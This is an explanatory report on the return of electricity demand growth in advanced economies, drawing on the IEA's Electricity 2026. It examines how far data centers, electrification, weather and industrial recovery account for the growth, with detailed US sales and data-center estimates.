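# The return of electricity demand growth in advanced economies: data centers and electrification in the IEA's Electricity 2026

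## What the IEA reported and how to read its figures

From about 2009, the world's advanced economies together used roughly the same amount of electricity each year while their economies grew. In February 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, reported that this period had ended. Advanced economies accounted for almost 20% of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, up from 17% in 2024, according to *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the summary of the IEA's yearly electricity report. Their share had been around 5% over the previous decade, according to *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, the IEA's review of 2025. The agency expects the share to average about 20% through 2030. A year earlier, in *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding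 a new Age of Electricity*, it had expected 15% for 2025-2027.

Emerging economies still accounted for most of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, at about 80% of the increase, with China alone contributing 58%. But advanced economies are adding to the total again. The IEA attributes this to data centers (buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI), electric vehicles, air conditioners, heat pumps and industry. It is harder to say how much each contributes, partly because of the definitions used.

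The IEA's founders set it up in 1974 to secure their oil supplies. It now has 32 member countries and covers every form of energy. *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives past figures and forecasts of demand, supply and carbon dioxide emissions for the world, its regions and selected countries. Its forecasts cover five years, to 2030, up from three in the previous edition, which leaves more room for assumptions to prove wrong. The forecast for the European Union (EU), for instance, assumes a moderate recovery in industry that had barely begun by 2025.

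### Units and definitions

Household meters measure electricity use in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A one-kilowatt heater uses one kWh in an hour. A terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for a country's yearly use, is one billion kWh, enough to supply about 274,000 households for a year if each used 10 kWh a day.

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use equal to one million kilowatts. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh over a year (8,760 hours), as much as 2.4 million of those households. At half that load, the total is 4.38 TWh. Developers usually give a data center's size in megawatts or gigawatts, and converting that to terawatt-hours per year requires knowing the building's average load.

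National figures for electricity use per person look large compared with the usage on a household bill because they also include factories, offices and shops. US use peaked at 13,700 kWh per person in 2005, and EU use peaked at 6,410 kWh in 2008. The IEA expects both to pass those peaks by 2030.

The IEA defines electricity demand as the electricity a country consumes in a year, excluding what power plants use to run themselves. In 2025, the world's plants generated 32,001 TWh and demand was 28,199 TWh. The plants' own use and losses in the wires would explain a gap of that size. The IEA adopted this net definition for the 2026 edition, so its older totals are not directly comparable with the new ones.

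The IEA's "advanced economies" are a broader group than the name suggests. The group consists of the 38 mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), plus Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania. It includes the whole EU, the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but also Mexico, Türkiye, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, where incomes are lower and many households do not yet own an air conditioner. It excludes Singapore and Taiwan, although both are rich. The group also differs from the IEA's own membership, because Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Israel count as advanced economies but are not IEA members.

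The IEA counts data centers in the buildings sector, along with homes and commercial premises, so they are part of the reason buildings led the growth in demand. Worldwide, the sector accounted for nearly 45% of the increase in 2025, or about 360 TWh. Data centers added 70 TWh, according to the IEA, or about a fifth of the growth in buildings and a little under 9% of all growth. In some countries the proportion is far higher.

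### From shares to terawatt-hours

The annex to the IEA's report gives yearly demand for the world and its main regions.

| Electricity demand, TWh | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (preliminary) | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 26,239 | 27,391 | 28,199 | 33,594 |
| United States | 4,029 | 4,142 | 4,231 | 4,657 |
| European Union | 2,430 | 2,469 | 2,492 | 2,787 |

There is no line for the advanced economies as a group, so readers have to calculate their growth in terawatt-hours from the percentages. World demand rose by 808 TWh in 2025, and the advanced economies accounted for "almost 20%" of that, or about 160 TWh. The United States added 89 TWh and the EU 23 TWh, which leaves roughly 50 TWh for all the other advanced economies. This remainder is approximate because each percentage point of rounding in "almost 20%" changes it by about 8 TWh.

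Advanced economies added less electricity demand in 2025 than in 2024, even though their share of global growth rose. World demand grew by 1,152 TWh in 2024, and their 17% share of that growth was about 196 TWh. In 2025, US growth slowed from 113 TWh to 89 TWh, and EU growth from 39 TWh to 23 TWh. The advanced economies' share rose because growth in Asia slowed more. India's demand increased by only 1.4% after four years of growth above 6%, as an early monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation pumps. Industrial demand in China also grew more slowly than the year before.

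The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the demand chapter of the same report, nonetheless dates the visible shift to 2025. That is defensible, because the agency's earlier figures show advanced economies using almost the same amount of electricity in 2024 as in 2021, so the growth in 2024 largely reversed an earlier decline. The contrast with the previous decade also holds in terawatt-hours. World demand grew by about 700 TWh a year between 2015 and 2025, and the advanced economies' 5% share of that was only 35 TWh a year. Even in 2025, a slower year, their demand grew by more than four times that amount.

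Growth rates, added terawatt-hours and shares of world growth can therefore lead to different conclusions about electricity demand. Africa's demand grew by 5.2% in 2025, more than twice the US rate of 2.1%. Yet Africa added 40 TWh, compared with 89 TWh in the United States, because African demand started from less than a fifth of the US level. A country's share of world growth also depends on how much demand grows elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2025, US growth fell in both percentage terms and terawatt-hours, while the US share of world growth rose from just under 10% to 11%.

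The forecast reverses that pattern. The IEA expects the United States to add 426 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or 85 TWh a year, close to the pace of 2025. Its share of world growth would still drop to about 8%, because the agency expects faster growth in Asia. The EU would add 295 TWh, or 59 TWh a year, up from 23 TWh in 2025. If advanced economies supply a fifth of world growth to 2030, they will add about 216 TWh a year, compared with 160 TWh in 2025. Almost all of that acceleration would have to come from the EU and the smaller advanced economies.

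Small differences in growth rates also add up. The IEA's summary gives EU demand growth as "around 2%" a year, while its annex gives 2.3%. Over five years, the lower rate would add about 259 TWh instead of 295 TWh, a difference larger than the EU's entire increase in demand in 2025.

The change in the advanced economies' expected share of demand growth, from 15% to about 20%, also needs to be converted to terawatt-hours. In early 2025 the IEA expected world demand to rise by 3,500 TWh over three years, and 15% of that is 175 TWh a year. The new forecast implies about 216 TWh a year. The advanced economies' share therefore rose by a third, but their expected annual growth in terawatt-hours rose by less than a quarter, because the agency now expects world demand to grow by slightly less each year. The comparison is rough, since the two forecasts cover different years and define demand differently.

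The IEA will revise all of these figures, including those for past years. In July 2026, its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) put world demand in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, about 400 TWh more than in February, but kept the growth rate at 3%. That change has little effect on the argument, but revisions to growth rates matter more. In early 2025 the agency estimated that US demand had grown by 2% in 2024, and a year later it put the figure at 2.8%. On US demand of about 4,000 TWh, the difference is about 32 TWh, or nearly 3% of the increase in world demand that year. This is about as large as the whole rise in the advanced economies' share of world growth, from 17% to almost 20%, so that one-year change deserves much less weight than the contrast with the previous decade.

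The forecast has held up so far, even though the loss of gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 drove up electricity prices in several regions from March onward. In its July update, the IEA still expected demand to grow by close to 2% in the United States and 2% in the EU in 2026, and by 3.6% worldwide. Evans (2026) reported in December, in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, that the agency's long-term scenarios had also changed little from the previous year despite the crisis.

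### Electrification, new uses and recovery

Accounts of rising demand often run together three things that have different causes and different prospects.

Electrification means replacing a fuel with electricity for the same job, so electricity use goes up and fuel use goes down. For example, a driver who trades a petrol car for an electric one makes the same trips, and a family that swaps a gas boiler for a heat pump heats the same rooms.

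New uses of electricity, such as data centers and air conditioners in homes that never had one, do not replace a fuel. Many heat pumps are harder to classify because they can replace a heating fuel and also cool the house in summer, but most equipment is easy to classify.

Demand can also grow because industry is recovering. A chemical plant that cut production when energy prices soared adds to demand growth in the year it restarts, even though it has no new equipment and no new use for electricity. Weather can have a similar effect, since a cold winter increases electricity use for heating, which falls again if the next winter is mild.

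The usual statistics do not separate these sources of growth. Transport comes closest, because nearly all the growth there comes from electric vehicles. The buildings sector mixes heat pumps with data centers and air conditioners. Growth in industry can come from an old factory returning to normal output or a new one making batteries or computer chips.

The IEA measures electrification as electricity's share of total final consumption, meaning all the energy that reaches final users. It expects this share to rise worldwide from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030. The share has stayed just above 20% in the United States and the EU, and is between 25% and 30% in Japan. In China it passed 27% in 2025, about double its 2005 level. A rising share does not necessarily mean that electricity is replacing other fuels, because the share rises whenever electricity use grows faster than the use of other energy.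 A new data center, for example, raises the share without replacing any fuel.

The growth that the IEA expects in EU electricity demand is only partly a recovery from the energy crisis. Industrial use fell by about 6% in each of the crisis years 2022 and 2023, rose by nearly 2% in 2024 and stayed roughly flat in 2025, which leaves it about a tenth below its 2021 level. The IEA does not expect total EU demand to regain its 2021 level before 2028. Of the roughly 300 TWh that it expects the EU to add by 2030, industry accounts for only about 50 TWh, and most of the rest comes from vehicles and buildings. Total demand could therefore return to its 2021 level before much of the lost industrial demand does.

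## Why demand was flat for about 15 years

After about 2009, the advanced economies kept adding people, floor space and equipment, but their electricity use barely rose. The IEA attributes this to more efficient equipment and the restructuring of industry. In *The mysterious case of disappearing electricity demand* (2019), the IEA estimated that demand in advanced economies had grown by 0.3% a year since 2010 and would have grown by 1.6% a year without efficiency improvements. Over seven years, those rates produce total increases of about 2% and nearly 12%.

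The higher figure is a model estimate, since nobody can meter electricity that people did not use, and it may be somewhat too high. *What Drives Energy Use?* (Benatia, Molinié and Pineau, 2026) cites research in which California's building codes and US home weatherization saved much less energy than engineers had projected. People also tend to use equipment more after it becomes more efficient, which offsets part of the saving.

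### Lighting, appliances and motors

The IEA estimates that efficiency measures introduced since 2000 saved almost 1,800 TWh in 2017, about a fifth of the electricity advanced economies used that year. It singles out lighting and appliances.

An LED bulb needs about 9 watts to give as much light as a 60-watt incandescent bulb. A household that replaces ten incandescent bulbs with LEDs and uses each for three hours a day saves about 560 kWh a year. That is about 15% of its electricity use if it previously used 10 kWh a day.

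Minimum efficiency standards for appliances and motors work more slowly. A standard bars the sale of new models that use too much electricity, but old ones keep running until their owners replace them, so the savings build up over many years. Standards cover 98% of refrigerators in advanced economies, and refrigerators' electricity use has dropped well below its 2009 high. Most households already owned a refrigerator, a washing machine and a television, which helped because many purchases replaced an older model.

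The largest savings came from factories. The IEA attributes over 40% of the slowdown in demand to industrial efficiency, which improved mainly because of strict standards for electric motors, which run pumps, fans, compressors and conveyors.

### Heavy industry

Metals and other heavy industries used around 53% of industrial electricity in advanced economies in 2000 and less than 45% in 2017, according to the same IEA commentary. Over that period, these economies' share of world steel production fell from 60% to 30%, and their share of aluminum production fell from around 60% to 25%.

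Those last figures overstate the retreat. World production was growing fast, so a country could lose half its share without closing a mill. US electricity sales are better evidence of an actual decline. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) found that sales to industry fell by 9% between 2000 and 2012, and that industry's share of total use fell from 30% to 26%. Relocation was only part of the reason, and the EIA also points to more efficient production and the 2009 recession, when industrial use dropped by 10% in one year.

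### Separating structure from efficiency

Economists can split a change in electricity use into parts, to see how much came from a different mix of industries and how much from efficiency. Perillo, Pereira da Silva and Cerqueira (2022), in *Decoupling efficiency from electricity intensity*, did this for the 27 current EU members and the United Kingdom from 1995 to 2019. They started from electricity intensity, the electricity used per unit of economic output, and wrote it as a sum over three sectors (industry, agriculture, and services together with transport). Each sector's term is a product:

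(sector's share of output) × (energy used per unit of the sector's output) × (electricity's share of that energy)

The three factors stand for structure, efficiency and electrification. For each one, the researchers calculated how much intensity would have changed if the other two had stayed at their 1995 values, giving more weight to sectors that use more electricity.

| Component, 1995-2019 | Index in 2019 (1995 = 1) | Effect on electricity intensity |
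|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.956 | -4.4% |
| Efficiency | 0.495 | -50.5% |
| Electrification | 1.291 | +29.1% |
| All three multiplied | 0.611 | -38.9% |

Electricity use per unit of output fell by 38.9% over 24 years, or about 2% a year, so output could grow by about 2% a year with no increase in electricity use.

The split between efficiency and electrification is less reliable than it looks, because "efficiency" here covers every fuel. If a factory insulates its gas furnace, its electricity use stays the same, but the method records an efficiency gain and an equal and opposite electrification effect, since electricity is now a larger share of a smaller energy total. Multiplying the two effects together removes this problem and gives the change in electricity use per unit of output, which fell by about 36% within sectors.

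The estimated structure effect is probably too small. With only three sectors, a shift from making steel to making medicines stays inside "industry" and counts as efficiency. Odyssee-Mure, a European project that tracks energy efficiency, compares individual branches of industry instead. Its *Impact of structural changes on industry intensity* attributes around 79% of the fall in industry's energy intensity since 2019 to shifts toward less energy-intensive branches. That figure covers all fuels and a later period that includes the energy crisis, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that restructuring mattered more than the 4.4% implies.

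Perillo and colleagues also excluded households, which have most of the refrigerators and many of the light bulbs. Their most useful result for the flat period is that from 2012 to 2019 the structure and electrification effects were both close to zero, and efficiency (in their broad sense) accounted for the whole decline in intensity. Electrification had increased electricity use for most of the years before 2012, so when it stalled, efficiency had less growth to offset.

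For the United States, Benatia and colleagues made a similar calculation for all energy, not just electricity. Energy use per person fell 12.8% between 2006 and 2022. Lower energy use per unit of activity, such as per square foot of floor or per mile driven, would have cut it by about 16 percentage points. Larger buildings offset part of that, and commercial floor space alone added 3.7 points. Weather made almost no difference over the whole period. These figures include energy lost in generating electricity, so they also fall when power plants become more efficient, and they can't be used to work out how much less electricity people used.

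### Electricity use and GDP

Until 1973, US electricity use grew faster than the economy because homes and factories were still electrifying. It then grew almost exactly as fast as GDP until the mid-1990s, when it began to fall behind, as the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey shows in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*. Electricity use had therefore been growing more slowly than GDP for more than a decade before it stopped growing.

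The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) examined US electricity sales from 1993 to 2012 and concluded that no single factor explained the trend. Efficiency programs and policies, warmer weather, GDP, electricity prices and long-term trends all appeared to matter. ACEEE is a research group that promotes efficiency, so one would expect it to stress that factor. The 2008-2009 recession is an obvious possible cause because sales peaked in 2007, but later figures count against it as the whole explanation. ACEEE (2016) reported that electricity use in 2015 was nearly identical to use in 2010, although the economy had grown by 11%.

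Some of the flatness in US electricity sales comes from rooftop solar, because a household with panels buys less electricity without necessarily using less. Koomey still finds no growth from 2018 to 2023 after adding rooftop solar back in.

The IEA now sees the gap between electricity growth and GDP growth closing in both the United States and the EU. It attributes this to electricity-intensive industries, air conditioning, data centers and electrification, which are adding demand faster than before. Worldwide, electricity use grew much faster than the economy in 2024, for the first time in three decades outside periods of economic shock, though this reversed slightly in 2025.

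The return of demand growth in advanced economies is still mostly a forecast. EU demand grew by only 0.9% in 2025. In the United States, Koomey finds growth of 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025 and calls it a "recoupling", but warns that one or two years do not make a trend. The IEA reports 2.8% and 2.1% for the same years, so the two sources differ on whether growth sped up or slowed down.

### Use per person

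When total electricity use is flat and the population grows, use per person falls. Use per person has been falling since around 2009 in the United States, the EU and Japan, according to the IEA.

The agency expects electricity use per person in the United States and the EU to pass its old peaks by 2030, but the annex to its report makes both look like close calls. The annex forecasts a US total of 4,657 TWh in 2030. Divided among today's roughly 340 million people, that is 13,700 kWh each, level with the 2005 peak, and population growth would lower the figure. For the EU, 2,787 TWh and about 450 million people give 6,190 kWh each, some 3% below the 2008 peak. The likeliest explanation for the discrepancy is that the per-person series counts electricity more broadly than the annex does, for instance by including what power plants use themselves. A new record in 2030 would mean that use per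 person had taken more than 20 years to recover.

### Why data centers did not break the pattern

Data centers at first looked like an exception to flat demand. Their electricity use in the United States roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, but it grew very little after about 2010 and was around 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

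The best-known account of the worldwide plateau in data center electricity use is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020). Masanet's team modeled the equipment inside data centers and its efficiency. They found that electricity use rose 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh, while the amount of computing, counted in virtual machines, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Other analysts had concluded that electricity use doubled in a decade because they assumed it would grow with internet traffic.

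Koomey (2020), one of the paper's authors, explains what made this possible in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. The energy that servers needed for a given amount of computing fell by a factor of four. Virtualization, which lets one physical server do the work of several, cut the number of servers per task by a factor of five, so the number of physical servers rose by only 30%. This limited electricity use because a server draws a good deal of power even when it is idle.

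Data center buildings also became more efficient. The ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy that reaches its computers fell by 25%. Companies were moving their computing from back rooms to very large "hyperscale" sites run by cloud providers. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale site, compared with over 30% in a less efficient company data center. The IEA counted 259 hyperscale sites in 2015 and expected 628 by 2021.

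If each virtual machine had needed as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010, data centers would have used about 1,260 TWh in 2018 instead of 205 TWh. This comparison is crude because computing would have cost more and customers would have bought less of it, but efficiency gains clearly offset a very large amount of demand growth.

It began to fail around 2017. Shehabi and colleagues attribute this to the number of servers in the United States growing again and to servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, becoming a significant part of the stock. US data centers used about 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. These estimates are based on equipment shipments, and Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) have since revised those for the earlier years slightly downward in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*.

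Data centers' electricity use grew by 3% a year before 2015 and by 10% a year afterward. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* lists cloud computing, online media and social networks among the causes, along with AI. The worldwide stock of servers grew by 4% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 8% a year from 2015 to 2023, while the move to large sites was slowing. GPU servers use less energy per task than conventional ones, but the new tasks they made possible added more energy use than this efficiency saved.

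In UC Santa Barbara's *The World's Data Plan*, Masanet expected the remaining efficiency potential to last "several more years" and warned of a possible sharp rise later in the decade.

### Large movements inside a flat total

US electricity demand stayed flat for at least five years after the plateau in data center use ended. According to Shehabi and colleagues, data centers accounted for 1.9% of US electricity use in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023, which implies a total of about 4,000 TWh in both years. Data center use grew by 100 TWh over that period, so all other uses combined must have fallen by about the same amount.

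"Stagnation" describes advanced economies as a group better than it describes individual countries. Demand fell in 18 of the IEA's 30 member countries between 2010 and 2017 and held steady or rose in the other 12. In Korea, industry was still pushing up electricity use per person. The EU's total demand, by contrast, fell by 1.5% a year from 2019 to 2023, according to Odyssee-Mure's *Sectoral Profile*, largely because of the energy crisis.

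Demand also stayed flat because heating and transport had been slow to switch to electricity. They added only 350 TWh of electricity demand in advanced economies between 2000 and 2017, about a fifth of what efficiency was saving by 2017. In the 2019 commentary, the IEA put electric cars at 1.2% of car sales, and only around 7% of households had switched from fossil fuels to electric heating since 2000.

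### Which savings can continue

Some of the savings could be made only once. A household that has replaced its last incandescent bulb will save little by swapping one LED for another. Standards for motors and refrigerators keep reducing demand until the old equipment has been replaced, after which further savings require tighter standards. A company can also move its servers from a back room to a hyperscale site only once. Heavy industry could shrink further, but the IEA expects US industrial demand to grow as manufacturing returns and new battery and semiconductor plants open.

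The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the energy needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in energy history, yet data centers' electricity use rose by 17% that year. In the agency's High Efficiency Case, efficiency improvements save more than 15%, but data centers still use about 970 TWh in 2035, more than double the 415 TWh of 2024. Use levels off, at around 700 TWh, only in a case that combines slower AI adoption with local bottlenecks and tight supply chains.

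It is harder to tell whether efficiency gains in the rest of the economy have slowed, because demand would start growing again even if they hadn't, as long as new uses grew fast enough. The IEA did not foresee how fast demand would grow. In 2019, one of its main scenarios had demand in advanced economies growing by 0.7% a year to 2040. It now forecasts growth to 2030 of 1.9% a year in the United States and 2.3% in the EU.

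## The United States: what drove growth from 2024 to 2026

The United States accounted for more than half of the growth in advanced economies' electricity demand in 2025, or 89 TWh of roughly 160 TWh. US demand had grown faster in 2024, by 113 TWh or 2.8%. But even the 2.1% growth in 2025 was more than three times the average rate of the previous decade, according to the IEA.

The EIA, which collects data from US utilities, reports slightly lower totals than the IEA. Suppliers sold 4,058 TWh to customers in 2025, according to the EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The agency's broader figure for consumption, which adds the electricity that factories and other sites generate and use themselves, is 4,195 TWh. That is 36 TWh, or just under 1%, below the IEA's 4,231 TWh. Rooftop solar, which utility sales leave out, probably explains much of the gap. The EIA's growth rates are close to the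 IEA's, with sales rising by 2.6% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025.

The sales figures are more useful than the IEA's total for finding causes, because the EIA splits them by type of customer.

| US electricity sales, TWh | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan-June 2025 | Jan-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 1,509 | 1,450 | 1,483 | 1,515 | 727 | 723 |
| Commercial | 1,391 | 1,408 | 1,451 | 1,493 | 715 | 739 |
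| Industrial | 1,020 | 1,009 | 1,035 | 1,042 | 509 | 513 |
| Transportation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 3,927 | 3,874 | 3,975 | 4,058 | 1,954 | 1,978 |

Commercial customers, which include offices, shops, schools, hospitals and most data centers, increased their electricity purchases by about 43 TWh in both 2024 and 2025. Households increased theirs by about 32 TWh in each year. Industrial purchases grew by 25 TWh in 2024 but only 8 TWh in 2025.

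Much of the apparent slowdown in sales growth from 2024 to 2025 is due to 2024 being a leap year. Sales averaged about 10.5 TWh a day in February 2024. Excluding the extra day, sales grew by about 2.3% in both years.

### Growth so far in 2026

In the first half of 2026, US electricity sales were 24 TWh, or 1.2%, higher than a year earlier. Commercial sales rose by the same amount, while a fall in household sales roughly offset a 4 TWh rise in industrial sales.

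In a hot August 2026, household electricity sales were 7.9% higher than a year earlier, commercial sales were 5.1% higher and industrial sales were 1.5% lower, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Total sales for the first eight months of the year reached 2,810 TWh, about 55 TWh (2%) more than the agency had earlier reported for the same months of 2025. Commercial customers accounted for about 39 TWh of the increase.

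True growth so far in 2026 is probably somewhat lower. The percentages for August imply that the EIA has raised its figure for August 2025 by nearly 0.5%. If it has raised the other months of 2025 by as much, growth so far in 2026 is closer to 1.5%, and growth in 2025 was closer to 2.5% than to 2.1%.

The agency's forecasts for 2026 have changed even more than its data. In January, the EIA (2026) expected electricity use to grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027. By October it expected 2.2% and 1.6%, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The October forecast had commercial use rising by 3.7% in 2026 and industrial use by 1.2%. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, attributes the 2026 rise in generation to the commercial sector and the hot summer. The agency expects slower growth in 2027, partly because it assumes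 a milder summer.

### How much of the growth was weather

Weather pushed up electricity demand in both 2024 and 2025. The IEA mentions a hotter summer in 2024 and a colder winter in 2025, when heating degree days rose by about 10%. Heating degree days measure how far, and for how long, temperatures stayed below 65°F, so a day that averages 40°F adds 25 heating degree days.

The EIA publishes degree days alongside its sales figures but no weather-adjusted growth rate, though monthly sales allow a rough estimate. Households bought 29 TWh more in January-March 2025 than in the same months of 2024, although the period was one day shorter. This was about 90% of their increase for the whole year. From May to September they bought 7 TWh less than a year earlier, because the summer of 2024 had been so hot. If weather caused both changes, total sales in 2025 would have grown by about 61 TWh without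 it, or 1.5% instead of 2.1%.

This probably subtracts too much for households, whose use would have changed a little in those months whatever the weather. It subtracts nothing for shops and offices, which also need heating.

Much of the growth in household sales in 2024 and 2025 only made up for a 59 TWh drop in 2023, so comparing 2025 with 2022 gives a better sense of the trend. Over those three years, household sales rose by 6 TWh, industrial sales by 22 TWh, and commercial sales by 103 TWh, or nearly 80% of the total increase. Total sales grew by 1.1% a year, about half the rate of 2024 and 2025. Weather in 2022 was not exactly normal either, but that probably doesn't change the conclusion that commercial customers account for most of the lasting growth.

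### The IEA's estimate for data centers

US electricity demand grew by 89 TWh in 2025, and the IEA estimated in April 2026 that data centers contributed around half of that growth. That is about 45 TWh, close to two-thirds of the 70 TWh that the agency says data centers added worldwide.

In February the IEA attributed "over 70%" of the growth to the buildings sector, which includes data centers, and in April it put the share at 80%. The EIA's sales figures suggest an even higher share, since households and commercial customers together accounted for 90% of the increase in 2025. Part of the difference arises because utilities record home car charging as residential sales, while the IEA counts that electricity as transport.

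The two agencies' figures can be combined into a rough account of the year.

| Growth in US demand, 2025 | TWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | about 45 | IEA, half of all growth |
| Other use in buildings | about 27 | IEA, 80% of growth less data centers |
| Industry | about 8 | EIA, sales to industrial customers |
| Transport and everything else | about 10 | Remainder |

This account is weakest on the commercial sector. Data centers reportedly added 45 TWh, but sales to all commercial customers rose by only 43 TWh. If both figures are right and nearly all data centers are commercial customers, then offices, shops, schools and hospitals together used slightly less electricity than in 2024, despite a colder winter.

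That is possible, because lighting and other equipment keep getting more efficient. Other explanations could also close the gap. "About half" could easily mean 40 TWh. The EIA may raise its figure for commercial sales in 2025, as it appears to have done for August. And some data centers are probably counted as industrial customers, since utilities can classify customers by how much electricity they use as well as by what they do. Still, an estimate much above 45 TWh would be hard to reconcile with the sales figures.

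### Estimating data center use without meters

Data centers have electricity meters, but there is no national total of the readings. Researchers estimate it from equipment data, building data or utility records.

The best-known equipment count comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in California whose figures Congress and industry analysts often rely on. In their December 2024 study, Shehabi and colleagues start with the number of servers, storage devices and network switches that manufacturers ship to US customers each year. They estimate how many are running at any time by assuming how long each type stays in service. They then estimate average power draw, which for servers depends on the power rating, how hard the machines work and how much power they draw while idle.

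The last step adds cooling and other overhead, using the ratio of total energy to computing energy, called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

data center electricity = (equipment in service × average power × 8,760 hours) × PUE

For example, one million servers that each draw 800 watts on average use 7 TWh a year. In buildings with a PUE of 1.3, the total is 9.1 TWh. The model does this calculation separately for many kinds of equipment and building, then adds the results.

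Using this method, Berkeley Lab (2025) reported that data center electricity use tripled from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023. The study projected 325 to 580 TWh by 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. The range is deliberately wide, with every uncertain assumption set to its lowest value for the low end and its highest for the high end.

In June 2026, Smith and colleagues updated the study and estimated that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. This is at the low end of what the first study expected for that year, because newer data showed fewer GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 and they revised their assumptions about how AI servers run. They have no purely historical figure for 2025 because their shipment data covered only the first three quarters of that year.

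Several of the inputs are uncertain. Analysts often estimate the number of AI chips by dividing sales revenue by an estimated average price. For the custom chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, the laboratory's data supplier has only a worldwide count. The researchers treat all of those chips as if they were in the United States, although Google also rents out its chips from sites in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

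Assumptions about how the servers run matter even more. The researchers assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power and that by 2030, servers answering users' requests will work at 20% of capacity on average. Raising both figures to 30%, with no extra servers, increases the model's total for 2030 by more than 20%.

Even so, most estimates of past use are fairly close. According to Smith and colleagues, most consultancies and research groups that have made such estimates find that use grew from 60-80 TWh around 2017 to 150-200 TWh by 2023.

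The laboratory's figures are also a check on the IEA's. They show that data centers' electricity use rose by about 16 TWh in 2024, or slightly more because the update lowered the 2023 figure. That is only around 15% of the year's growth in demand. The IEA estimates that data centers added nearly three times as much in 2025 and accounted for half of demand growth. Their share over the two years would be around 30%.

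Data center use may well have grown by the IEA's 45 TWh in 2025. The laboratory's central forecast is for average growth of about 25% a year from 2024 to 2028, which would have added 48 TWh in 2025. But this is weaker support for the IEA's figure than it looks, because Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, so an error in the shipment data or in the assumptions about power draw could affect both. Commercial sales also grew by almost the same amount in 2024 as in 2025. If data centers added nearly 30 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, other commercial use must have gone from strong growth to a slight decline. The hot summer and the leap day explain some of that change, but perhaps not all of it.

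The EIA's model gives a lower estimate. It puts electricity use by servers alone at about 105 TWh in 2025, or 7% of commercial electricity use. Storage, networking and cooling would have to nearly double that figure to reach Berkeley Lab's total for 2024.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) builds its estimate from a list of 403 very large sites that were operating between May 2024 and April 2025, with an average capacity of 40 megawatts. The published version estimates that they use about 82 TWh a year, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). Running at full capacity all year, these sites would use about 141 TWh, so the estimate implies that they run at just under 60% of capacity on average.

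A list like this is easier to check than a shipment model because anyone can look at the buildings. But it leaves out smaller data centers and any large ones the researchers could not verify, so 82 TWh is a minimum.

A count of data center buildings can miss much of the sector's electricity use, as it did in Virginia. The study's 142 sites there use about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, estimates from its customer records that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The two percentages cover different territories and slightly different periods, but those differences don't fully explain the gap.

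### Plans for a national survey

The EIA had tried to collect data directly in 2024, when it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners. The survey stopped after two mining companies sued, the journalist Laila Kearney reported.

In March 2026, the EIA (2026) began three voluntary pilot studies of data center energy use in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies that run data centers there and planned to ask each about at least one site.

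On November 27 the EIA proposed a yearly national survey of every data center with at least one megawatt of computing capacity, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only totals. It is unclear from the proposal whether companies would have to answer. That could matter a great deal, because the largest operators have been reluctant to disclose their energy use. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

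Utilities may also have to report on computing sites. On December 1, Congress passed a bill directing the EIA to add these sites to the form utilities already use to report their sales, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

The first national survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026, so the 2026 figure for US data center electricity use may be the first based mainly on meter readings. The figures for 2024 and 2025 will probably remain estimates.

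### What sales in individual states show

State sales data are a more independent test because they come from utility bills and don't depend on assumptions about chips. If data centers drive the growth, commercial sales should have risen most in the states where companies built them.

Data centers drove the growth in commercial electricity sales in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. Commercial sales there rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, according to the EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). Only Texas added more. Commercial sales nationwide rose by 133 TWh, so Virginia, with less than 3% of the country's population, accounted for more than a fifth of the increase.

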